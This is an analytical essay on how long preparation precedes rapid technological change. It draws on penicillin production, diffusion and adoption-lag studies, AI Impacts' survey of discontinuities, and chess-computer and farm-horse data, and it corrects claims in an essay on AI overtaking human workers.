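# Slow preparation before rapid technological change: historical cases, mechanisms and lessons for forecasting

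## What counts as preparation, take-off and sudden change

Preparatory work is the improvement, infrastructure, data, skill or research that a technology needs before it can spread widely, whether or not anyone did the work for that purpose. Historians and economists have found much of it behind technologies that seemed to arrive within a few years. If preparation leaves traces, forecasters might be able to use them as early warning of a transformative technology, one that changes the economy or society on the scale of steam power or electricity. To use them this way, forecasters need some agreement on what "sudden" means, and people apply the word to quite different things. The history of penicillin, the first true antibiotic, shows these differences.

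### Penicillin from 1928 to 1945

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday on 3 September 1928 and noticed that bacteria had not grown around a mould on one of his culture plates. He published his findings in June 1929 but mentioned medical use only in passing. His assistants could not purify the active substance, penicillin. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, it seemed at that stage most likely to be used for separating one kind of bacteria from another in mixed cultures. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that a decade passed without progress towards a drug.

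Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. They used it to protect mice from streptococci in 1940, and in February 1941 they treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who improved within days but died after the supply ran out. British industry had no spare capacity, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley travelled to the United States that summer. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of maize milling, and found a strain that grew well submerged in a tank. In 1943 the War Production Board picked 21 firms to make the drug and gave them priority for building materials. Pfizer opened the first large submerged-culture plant on 1 March 1944. It had fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks and, according to the American Chemical Society (2008), occupied a converted ice plant.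 American output rose 79-fold in one year, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, and passed 6,800 billion in 1945.

That account still leaves out most of the preparation, which was done by people who were not working towards penicillin. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, traced the manufacturing know-how to 1917, when James Currie, a government dairy chemist, found that a common mould makes citric acid from sugar. Currie moved to Pfizer, tried to grow the mould in deep tanks, failed, and settled for shallow trays. In 1929 the firm began growing mould submerged in small flasks to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. Early results with submerged mould were poor. A German paper of 1930 reported that 19 per cent of the sugar had turned to acid after forty days, against 90 per cent in a shallow layer. Chemists in Prague, Delft and Washington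 kept working on the method through the 1930s, mostly in institutions of low standing. The Washington group moved to Peoria just before Florey arrived there, and Jasper Kane, who led Pfizer's penicillin work, had started out as Currie's assistant.

Bud concludes that this know-how made the wartime programme possible. The British case supports him. The first firm to manufacture for the Oxford team held a licence for Pfizer's tray process, had no experience of deep fermentation, and stayed with trays. But know-how was not enough. Florey's strain gave only traces of penicillin when submerged, so deep fermentation was of little use until the Peoria staff found a better mould. Konrad Bernhauer in Prague, the central figure in the field before the war, developed his own deep process during the war, but the German authorities gave it little priority until it was too late.

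### Looking for the jump

By 1944 penicillin was the main treatment for syphilis in the British and American armed forces, so the record of that disease is a reasonable place to look for a sudden change. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, examined it in a wider survey of technological trends. The group counted a jump in a measured trend as a discontinuity if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

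AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports no sudden change in syphilis deaths or cases. The largest departure from trend in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equalled about five years of progress. It came around 1940, two years before the country had enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients, and a national control campaign that began in 1938 may account for part of it. Reported cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, and the largest single step, in 1944, equalled four years of progress. The result for cases is weak because the series starts in 1941, which leaves hardly any earlier trend for comparison. The record of deaths is much longer, but syphilis tends to kill many years after infection, so even a very good cure would lower the death rate slowly.

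Supply also limited penicillin's effect. In 1943, the first patients American doctors cured of syphilis with penicillin received 1.2 million units each. At that dose, the entire output of 1943 would have treated about 17,500 people, and the output of 1944 about 1.4 million.

The older treatment for syphilis, injections of arsenic and bismuth compounds over about a year, cured more than 90 per cent of the patients who finished it. Penicillin at first cleared the blood test in about 85 per cent. The two figures may not use the same standard of success, but they do not suggest that penicillin was much better at curing the disease. It was much easier to complete, however. As few as a quarter of patients had stayed on arsenic long enough to receive a curative dose, whereas nearly all could complete a course of penicillin, which took about eight days.

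Whether penicillin counts as a discontinuity in syphilis treatment depends on the past progress it is compared with. *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace 2015), an earlier study of the case, estimated that if penicillin cured four times as many of the people offered treatment, and little had improved since the arsenic drug salvarsan of 1910, the gain would equal at least thirty years of progress. The 2020 study leans against a discontinuity, on the grounds that salvarsan had itself been an enormous advance on mercury, so the trend before penicillin was already steep. Neither study had the data to settle the question.

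### Capability, cost, adoption and attention

Output of the drug jumped 79-fold, but deaths from a disease it cures showed no sudden change in the same decade. Both can be true because a technology has at least four histories, and each can be slow or fast independently of the others.

Technical capability is what a technology can do when used properly. Penicillin barely improved the capability to treat syphilis but greatly improved it for other infections, though even there sulfa drugs had already come on to the market in the later 1930s.

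Cost means the price plus every other burden on the user. The American price of penicillin fell more than 200-fold, from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to under ten cents in 1949. Penicillin also shortened syphilis treatment from a year to a week, which counts as a reduction in cost although it doesn't appear in any price series.

Adoption is the number of people or firms using a technology. At the end of 1942, fourteen years after penicillin was discovered, the United States had enough of it to treat fewer than 100 patients. The public could buy the drug at American pharmacies from 15 March 1945, and in Britain, on prescription, from June 1946.

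Public attention to penicillin came more than two years before civilian use. A leading article in *The Times* of London on 27 August 1942 set off a dispute over credit, and the BBC broadcast its first programme on the drug eight days later (Shama, 2008, *Auntibiotics*). Florey complained to the BBC that such publicity had brought him "a flood of pathetic letters" asking for a substance nobody could supply. Attention can just as easily lag, since outsiders have little to notice when a technology has few users.

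A claim that a technology "came out of nowhere" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says which of these they mean. Much of the disagreement over historical cases comes from one writer looking at adoption and another at capability.

### Stages in the life of a technology

An invention is the first working form of an idea, and commercial introduction is its first sale. The two can be decades apart. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) gives the example of the personal computer. Engineers conceived of it in the 1950s, it became technically possible in the 1960s, and the first products went on sale in 1974. Sales stayed low until 1982, when they rose by 291 per cent to more than 3 million machines.

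That last event is a take-off, the point at which adoption or sales begin to grow fast after a long period at a low level. A product that sells almost nothing can triple its sales without anything important having happened, so to date take-offs, Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, required a larger percentage rise when the base was small than when it was large. By their rule, household durables introduced after the Second World War took off when, on average, only 1.7 per cent of the market had bought one.

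The formative phase is the period between a technology's first repeated commercial use and the start of its mass adoption. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measure it from the first sale that led to a continuing series of products until 2.5 per cent of potential users have adopted the technology. Other defensible dates give very different durations. Wind power had its first applications in the 1890s, but no continuing series followed until nearly a century later, in Denmark. Its formative phase lasted 15 years by Bento and Wilson's preferred dates and 115 by the widest ones. For penicillin, the end date is the difficulty. Bayus and colleagues date the low-sales period of antibiotics in the United States to 1948–1955, by which time factories had been making penicillin by the trillion units for years. Judged by production, the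 take-off would fall in 1944.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. Its speed and extent often depend on complements, the things a technology needs to be useful, such as a redesigned factory, a standard or a trained workforce. General-purpose technologies depend on complements most. These are technologies that much of the economy uses and that prompt further inventions in the sectors using them. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Bento and Wilson argue that the steam engine had a long formative phase because it needed other inventions before it could become important in several industries.

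### The logistic curve

Diffusion often traces an S shape, and the simplest formula for one is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, and t0 is the midpoint, when half of them have adopted. The constant k, measured per year, sets the speed of growth, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The curve solves the equation ds/dt = k s(1 - s), so the rate of new adoption is proportional to both the share who have the technology and the share who lack it. While s is small, (1 - s) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The share rises fastest at t0, by k/4 per year, and then more slowly as the market fills.

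Researchers often express speed as the changeover time, the number of years from 10 to 90 per cent, which is about 4.4/k for a logistic curve with growth rate k. If the changeover takes 20 years, k is about 0.22, and the earlier climb from 0.1 to 10 per cent takes about 21 years. The number of users grows by roughly a quarter each year through most of that early period, with no abrupt change at 10 per cent. But someone who looks only at the absolute number sees two decades of very little growth followed by a rapid rise.

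Steady exponential growth can therefore look abrupt from a distance, but it does not explain every abrupt rise. Golder and Tellis found that sales of new household durables rose sharply at take-off, by over 400 per cent on average. A market growing fivefold a year along a logistic curve would go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size in under three years, far faster than most household goods do. The growth rate must therefore have changed at those take-offs, which a curve with a single fixed k cannot represent. Golder and Tellis add that researchers who fit diffusion curves frequently use data only from the take-off onwards, which leaves out the years of preparation.

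A second difficulty for forecasting is that s is a share of *eventual* users, and nobody knows early on how many there will be. Bento and Wilson could use s because the markets they studied had already filled or nearly filled.

### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

A trend can break through a jump or a change in growth rate. In a jump, the level shifts at once, and progress may then continue at its old pace from the new level. When the growth rate changes, the level need not shift at once, but the gap from the old trend widens every year. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was almost entirely a jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and nobody built a larger one for some forty years.

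Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, measures the size of a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. This unit is convenient, but the result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. For example, the record for the brightest artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until the early 1940s, and then by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years, largely because of lasers. Doubling the record would have counted as about 139 years of progress at the old rate, but only about 13 months at the new one.

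The two kinds of break can also occur together. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) rose slowly from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to around 30 by 1986. A new compound took it above 90 the following year, and related materials had reached about 125 by 1988. A forecaster who treated the first jump as a one-off would have missed the further rise.

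### How preparation works

The mechanisms of preparation differ in what is missing before take-off. Sometimes the technology lacks performance, and although it improves steadily, it is useless for a given purpose until one quantity passes a threshold. Aeroplanes were faster than ocean liners for years before 1919, when one first had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping. That flight raised the speed record for the crossing about fourfold.

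In other cases the technology works well but earns firms little, because their buildings, jobs and routines are arranged around what it replaces, and each firm has to change these itself. Networks and standards can't be supplied by any single user. A telephone is not much use until other people have one, and equipment from different makers has to work together. Data archives tend to grow as a by-product of other work, and the people who keep them may not know how they will later be used. Skill and research can build up in people and laboratories long before there is any demand for them, as happened with the fermentation of gluconic acid.

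One case may involve more than one mechanism. Penicillin drew on stored skill, but it also had to cross a threshold in yield. George Merck, head of the drug company, had doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin at the existing yields. At a meeting in New York in December 1941, Robert Coghill of the Peoria laboratory reported the results with corn-steep liquor. Merck immediately said that if his own laboratories could confirm them, industry would make the kilogram that Florey wanted.

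## How long preparation lasted and how abrupt the change was

Penicillin output jumped in 1944, sixteen years after Fleming's 1928 observation. A forecaster cannot judge from one case whether that is a long or short wait. Several research groups have timed many technologies using a common rule, and one group has counted the jumps in a large set of trends.

### From first sale to take-off

Bento and Wilson measured the formative phase of 16 energy technologies, a category they define broadly enough to include bicycles, washing machines and mobile phones as well as steam engines and power stations. They studied each technology in the market where it first caught on, such as the United States for cars and Denmark for wind power. Using their preferred end point of 2.5 per cent adoption, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20. It ranged from 4 to 85 years, but 11 of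 the 16 technologies took between 13 and 25. The stationary steam engine took 85 years, which alone raises the mean by about four years.

When Bento and Wilson used the earliest start and the latest end given by any of their indicators, the mean rose to 75 years. Their dates for six of the technologies show how much estimates can differ.

| Technology | Preferred dates | Years | Widest dates | Years |
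|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 1717–1802 | 85 | 1712–1880 | 168 |
| Cars | 1888–1911 | 23 | 1873–1955 | 82 |
| Wind power | 1977–1992 | 15 | 1887–2002 | 115 |
| Jet aircraft | 1952–1959 | 7 | 1939–1979 | 40 |
| Mobile phones | 1979–1993 | 14 | 1946–2001 | 55 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 1980–2000 | 20 | 1973–2000 | 27 |

The choice of start date accounts for 90 of the 100 extra years for wind power, but only 15 of the extra 59 for cars, the gap between a steam vehicle of 1873 and the Benz car of 1888. The other 44 come from the end date, because the latest indicator is 1955, when the cumulative engine capacity of American cars reached a tenth of its eventual total. Few people would say that American motoring was still in preparation by then, so 82 years is best treated as an outer limit. The long figure for wind is harder to dismiss, because Bento and Wilson date the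 dominant design of the wind turbine to a Danish machine of 1957, twenty years before their preferred start. At least some of the relevant preparation therefore falls outside the 15 years.

They also asked what makes the phase short. It averaged 17 years for ready substitutes, which fit existing infrastructure and serve an existing demand, and 31 years for technologies that needed new infrastructure or new habits. This evidence is weak because the researchers sorted the technologies by their own judgement, the groups had only five and six members, and the difference is significant only at the 0.2 level, far looser than the usual 0.05. Without the steam engine, the slower group's average drops to about 20 years.

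*Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) provides better support, using a hazard model of 15 energy technologies. The model estimates the chance that a technology still in its formative phase will leave it in a given year, and how that chance varies with other factors. Being a ready substitute had a stronger effect on that chance than either price or installed capacity. The sample is still small, and two of the three researchers also did the earlier study.

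Three of the four shortest formative phases belong to catalytic cracking in oil refineries (4 years), jet aircraft (7) and nuclear power (13). Bento and Wilson link all three to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property. They conclude that extreme demand may shorten a formative phase. But they start the phase for jets in 1952 and the one for nuclear power in 1954, after the wartime work had ended. These two phases may therefore look short partly because the dates leave out earlier preparation.

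*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covered more ordinary goods, 30 consumer and industrial products sold in the United States. According to Bento and Wilson's summary, these took an average of 30 years to get from invention to first sale and another 14 to reach take-off. Bayus and colleagues later published the dates of first sale and take-off for the same 30 products, which give a mean gap of just under 14 years and a median of 10. Compact disc players took off two years after they went on sale, and electric blankets took 37. On these averages, someone who starts watching a technology at its first sale misses about the first two-thirds of the time between invention and take-off.

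The two data sets overlap a little, so they can be checked against each other. They agree fairly well on American cars, which took off in 1909 according to one and reached the 2.5 per cent mark in 1911 according to the other. They hardly agree on American washing machines. Bento and Wilson place the formative phase between 1908 and 1923, while Bayus and colleagues, who took most of their dates from a directory of manufacturers, have the product going on sale in 1921 and taking off in 1933. The two periods are similar in length, at 15 and 12 years, but overlap by only two years. Averages over many products are probably more trustworthy than the dates for any one of them.

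Agarwal and Bayus also found that the number of competing firms rose before sales did in all 30 markets, according to *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Prices were a less consistent sign. Sales of turbojet engines, for example, grew while prices were rising. They argue that new competitors improve the product, build up distribution and make the market look legitimate to other firms, and that these effects often matter more than low prices.

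### From invention to the average country

Growth economists have measured a different interval, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates it for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using records that begin in 1820.

They inferred when each country adopted steamships from the shape of later records, such as shipping tonnage, rather than looking up the year of the first purchase. They used the same approach for other technologies, such as computers. Their model treats a technology as a growing range of production methods. Each new method adds more when a country has few of them than when it has many, so use rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens. A steep rise in the data therefore suggests recent adoption. American steamship tonnage was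 already on the flatter part of the curve early in the record, and the model puts adoption at 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The same method gives 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 in the version published two years later under the same title. About a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs gave no usable estimate, mostly because the model implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

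These lags combine the time a technology needed to become useful anywhere with the time it then took to cross borders, so they don't measure preparation alone. A poor country may wait decades for a technology that already works well elsewhere. Still, differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18 per cent.

### Whether diffusion is speeding up

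Comin and Hobijn found that when one technology was invented ten years after another, its adoption lag in the average country was 4.3 years shorter. Half of the countries in their data took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before digital technology. They add that the trend cannot continue forever, because a lag that shrinks by a fixed number of years must eventually reach zero.

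The newest measurement is in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the 2026 World Intellectual Property Report. They applied much the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with some series running to 2023, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag shrank by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention, so it halved roughly every 62 years. For technologies introduced after 1990, it shrank by 5.7 per cent a year, so it halved about every 12 years.

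That last figure describes mobile networks rather than technology in general, because the only post-1990 technologies in the data are 2G, 3G and 4G, which have average lags of 8, 7 and 2 years. Fink and colleagues date each of these networks from its public launch, but they date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 prototype. Solar power has a lag of 56 years and electric cars 37. Part of the contrast must come from these different starting points. The measure for mobile networks also makes adoption look faster, because it counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

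Data on young technologies also leave out late adopters. 4G was launched in 2009, so an average based on data ending in 2023 excludes any country that takes more than 14 years to adopt it. The paper's summary says that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimates of 7 and 2 years for the two technologies that appeared after 2000.

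The decline in lags over two centuries still looks solid. In the same data, the average lag falls from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 51 for the telephone, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger aviation, and all of these technologies are old enough for a long lag to have shown up. The evidence for a recent sharp acceleration, however, comes from a single family of products.

In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) studied 25 technologies and found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how long they took to adopt a technology but widened in how much they eventually used it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

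The evidence is divided on whether preparation in the *first* market has become shorter, which a forecaster of something wholly new needs to know. Bento and Wilson saw no clear trend among their energy technologies. Electric bicycles, one of the most recent, took 35 years in China. Among the consumer and industrial products listed by Bayus and colleagues, however, the fifteen that went on sale by 1941 took an average of 19 years to take off, and the fifteen introduced from 1946 onward took 9.

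Some of that drop is an artefact, because a study of successes published in 2002 could not include a product introduced in 1984 that needed thirty years to take off. This does not explain the whole drop, because the seven products introduced between 1946 and 1954 took an average of 10 years, although the study could have captured waits of up to half a century. The mix of goods also shifted from household appliances towards electronics, and Bento and colleagues note that entertainment goods such as compact discs tend to take off faster than appliances. Bento and Wilson also cite earlier work on consumer durables that found no shortening of the time before launch.

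Technologies probably now spread between countries much faster than before, and consumer goods may spend less time on the market before they take off. There is little evidence that the work before the first sale has become faster, or that technologies needing new infrastructure now mature sooner. The faster spread between countries also has limits, since Bento and colleagues found that formative phases were still long in the second wave of countries and saw signs of acceleration only in the last regions to adopt.

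### How much progress arrived in jumps

How abrupt a change was has to be measured separately from how long the preparation lasted. The broadest attempt to measure abruptness is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building height to explosive strength.

Each jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years since the last record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Where a trend was exponential, the calculation uses percentage growth instead. This method matters for cases of slow preparation because a record that stands still for a century and then makes up all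 the expected progress at once counts as no jump, as AI Impacts (2019) points out in its description of the method.

The researchers classed a discontinuity of at least a hundred years as large. They called one robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

Ten events produced large robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
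- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- the superconductor of 1987 that worked above 90 kelvin

Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. The jumps varied widely in size. The superconductor's equalled 140 years of earlier progress, and that of nuclear weapons equalled about 7,000 years. Weight for weight, chemical explosives had taken around a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

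On average, large robust jumps supplied 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. The rest included smaller and doubtful jumps, so it was not all smooth. Twenty-six of the 38 trends had no large robust jump. Particle accelerators, telecommunications bandwidth and the ratings of chess programs all advanced fairly steadily.

The jumps were also concentrated in measures that matter less. Grace separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its overall value or to basic science. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun threw shells about 25 miles up, against a previous known record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump only for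 short messages, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The shape of the earlier trend affects how far ahead a technology appears as much as the trend's speed does. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

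The choice of trends limits the survey more than any single calculation does. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty and some by searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs, and picked those likely to contain jumps. The frequency of jumps in the survey is therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general. One researcher judged whether each jump was robust. Grace expected that closer checking might change one or two of the ten events, and would have been surprised if it changed more than three. Like the studies of duration, the survey includes few technologies that failed.

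Fifteen of the 38 trends changed growth rate sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely. This is the most interesting result for forecasters, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

Discontinuities and sharp changes of pace coincide partly because of the method used to identify them. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. One year at the new rate equals about 14 years at the old one, so the change of pace would have registered as a discontinuity within a year even without a sudden jump in the record. It is also more useful to start from the discontinuities, because a forecaster would see those first. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity, and in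 14 of them one coincided with a sharp change of pace. This proportion is high, but the sample was chosen for its discontinuities.

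## Steady improvement that crosses a threshold

Several of the jumps that Grace counted came from quantities that had grown smoothly for years. This can happen when an outcome depends on whether a trend has passed some fixed level, such as the strength of a rival or the price of whatever people already use. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses this idea in his short essay "Horses" (December 2025), which draws on chess computers and American farm horses to argue that AI may overtake human workers abruptly. His chess example needs a small correction, and his horse example needs a larger one.

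### Computer chess

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of games. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players each expect 50 per cent, and a player 200 points ahead expects 76. For an expected score of 90 per cent, 10^(-d/400) must equal 1/9, so d is 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points. A player who expects 10 per cent is 382 points behind, so moving from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 763 points.

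Jones put the gain in chess computers' strength at about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and wrote that a grandmaster who won nine games in ten against them would lose nine in ten a decade later. At that rate, the reversal would take about 15 years, and the computer would score about 66 per cent after ten. A reversal in ten years would require a gain of 76 points a year.

| Time relative to equality | Computer's lead in points | Computer's expected score |
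|---|---|---|
| 20 years before | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15 years before | −750 | 1.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
| Equality | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | 250 | 81% |
| 10 years after | 500 | 95% |

This is the logistic curve again, with k at about 0.29 per year. Five years of progress add 31 percentage points to the score just before equality but only one point at the top of the table, which nobody could detect in a few exhibition games. A note on Jones's essay at jzhao.xyz describes how people on the flat part of the curve see a wide margin and mistakenly assume that they have as much time left as the approach has already taken. Ratings give better warning, because programs can earn them by playing one another while humans are still winning every game.

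The change is sharper still if only the result of a long match matters. Leaving draws aside, a player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game has about a 98 per cent chance of winning a 101-game match. A computer that improves by 50 points a year takes less than three years to go from 40 to 60 per cent per game, and so from almost certain defeat in such a match to almost certain victory. Similarly, a small advantage can settle the choice for buyers who compare two machines carefully over many hours of use.

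Whether the underlying progress counts as steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Each gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the odds of scoring against a fixed opponent by about 1.33, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose close to linearly from 1984 to 2018. The association plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The most notable departure from the trend was a jump of four years' progress in 2008, which was partly an artefact because the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, joined the list. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) offers little independent confirmation because it draws on the same association's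 ratings, and its values up to 2019 were copied by hand from a video.

Fifty points a year is slightly too high for the longer run. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program at about 800 points in 1957, roughly a beginner's level, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020. That is a gain of 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year after that. Those rates would lengthen the reversal to between 16 and 18 years. The 1957 figure comes from a graph whose sources the researchers could not trace.

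Judged by Elo rating, chess programs became superhuman in 2006, when Rybka's 2,902 passed the 2,851 of Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human. The comparison is loose, because Elo ratings are strictly comparable only among players who play one another, and the programs had earned theirs mostly against other programs. Matches against reigning world champions point to about the same period. Machines scored 0 out of 2 in 1989, 2 out of 6 in 1996, 3½ out of 6 in 1997, 4 out of 8 in 2002 and 4 out of 6 in 2006. The 1997 winner, IBM's Deep Blue, ran on specialised hardware, so it does not belong on the same trend line as programs for ordinary computers. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005.

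The change also looks sudden only if the rival's strength stays fixed. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the deciding match in 1978 by 3½ to 1½ and beat another leading program 4–0 in 1984, then lost 4–0 in 1989. The annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, which matched equal numbers of humans and computers from 1986 to 1997, show almost no such reversal. Computers took 46 per cent of the points in the first year and 50.5 per cent in the last. In 1993, The Independent's *Chess* reported, they outscored the humans for the first time, by 98½ to 93½. The computers had improved greatly by 1997, but the human teams had also become stronger. The early teams consisted mostly of local players, while the later ones included grandmasters.

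Computers overtook human chess players as a whole slowly, taking about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play by AI Impacts' count. A weak club player and Kasparov each went from beating computers to losing to them fairly quickly, but the club player did so decades earlier.

### Farm horses and two kinds of engine

Jones's other example is the steady improvement of engines, by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. Jones says this had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, but that 90 per cent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The American farm census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* do not support the 90 per cent figure.

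| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Change since the row above (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | |
| 1880 | 12.2 | +7.8 |
| 1900 | 21.5 | +9.4 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +3.7 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −6.3 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −5.0 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −6.3 |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −4.7 |

The number fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by nearly 90 per cent, about twice as long as Jones said. Including city horses does not explain the difference. Time magazine put their number at 1.8 million in the mid-1920s, and even if all of them had still been working in 1930 and were gone by 1950, the total would have fallen by only 63 per cent.

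After 1920 farms lost roughly five or six million horses and mules each decade, so the decline was nearly linear. In percentage terms it looks like a collapse, because similar losses came out of a shrinking stock. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), using slightly different counts, reports falls of 44 per cent in the two decades to 1940, 46 per cent in the 1940s and 57 per cent in the next eight years.

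However, the number of animals is a poor measure of how much work they did. By 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. Csorba's figures for machinery show a much faster change. Multiplying the number of mowers by the average area each one cut gives horses about 74 per cent of the mowing in 1941 and about 5 per cent in 1956. For planting maize and cotton, their share fell from about 79 per cent to 12. The 1941 shares assume that every farm with a tractor used it for all such work, so the true shares that year were probably higher. On this evidence, Jones was right about a rapid reversal in field work, but the number of animals fell more slowly.

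The example is weaker on the long period of improvement before that reversal. Improvement of 20 per cent a decade compounds to about 38-fold over two centuries. That is roughly the gain in the fuel efficiency of steam engines, which turned less than 1 per cent of their heat into work in the early eighteenth century and around 20 per cent in the best engines two hundred years later. But fuel efficiency had little effect on whether an engine could replace a farm horse. A steam engine needed a boiler, water and an attendant, and was too heavy to pull a cultivator between rows of maize. Farmers did use steam for threshing and some heavy ploughing, but animals still did most other field work.

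Steam also complemented horses in some uses, so improving it raised the demand for them. The number of horses on American farms grew almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920. Population growth explains much of the rise, but railways created work for horses too. Horses hauled goods to and from the stations, and they ploughed the plains, which railways had made profitable to farm. In the block of states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, the number of horses and mules rose from 0.2 million in 1840 to 7.8 million in 1920.

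The petrol engine could replace farm horses because it was light enough to move itself and a plough across soft ground, and one person could run it. A single trend line through steam and petrol engines therefore joins a technology that increased the number of horses to one that reduced it. The relevant trend is the cost of light, mobile power, which begins with the petrol engines of the 1880s. It took about 35 years from then for the number of farm horses to begin falling and about 60 for tractors to take over most of the mowing, which is still a long preparation but far shorter than two centuries.

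The note at jzhao.xyz gives another reason the decline in horses went so far. People wanted horses only for traction, and cheaper traction increased their demand for engines. This explanation fits the decades after 1920 but not the nineteenth century, when cheaper steam transport increased the demand for animals.

The threshold also varied from farm to farm and changed over time. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the American South which found that a tractor cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some tasks compared with mules. Many small cotton and tobacco farms still kept their mules because they could not afford a tractor and its implements. Two southern regions held 17 per cent of the country's horses and mules in 1920 and 38 per cent in 1958. Jobs outside farming drew people off the land, and the remaining farms merged into larger ones that could keep a tractor busy. Manufacturers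 meanwhile made tractors more versatile, with interchangeable equipment. An engine that improves by 20 per cent a decade gets only about a third better in fifteen years. That gain alone probably would not have carried most farms past their break-even point between 1941 and 1956.

The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service. This is an average increase of 9 per cent a year, and by 1954 tractors outnumbered horses and mules. In the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture was already responding to the decline in horses by advising farmers to breed more mares, and the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a special study of the decline's causes and effects.

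### Distances that a machine must cover

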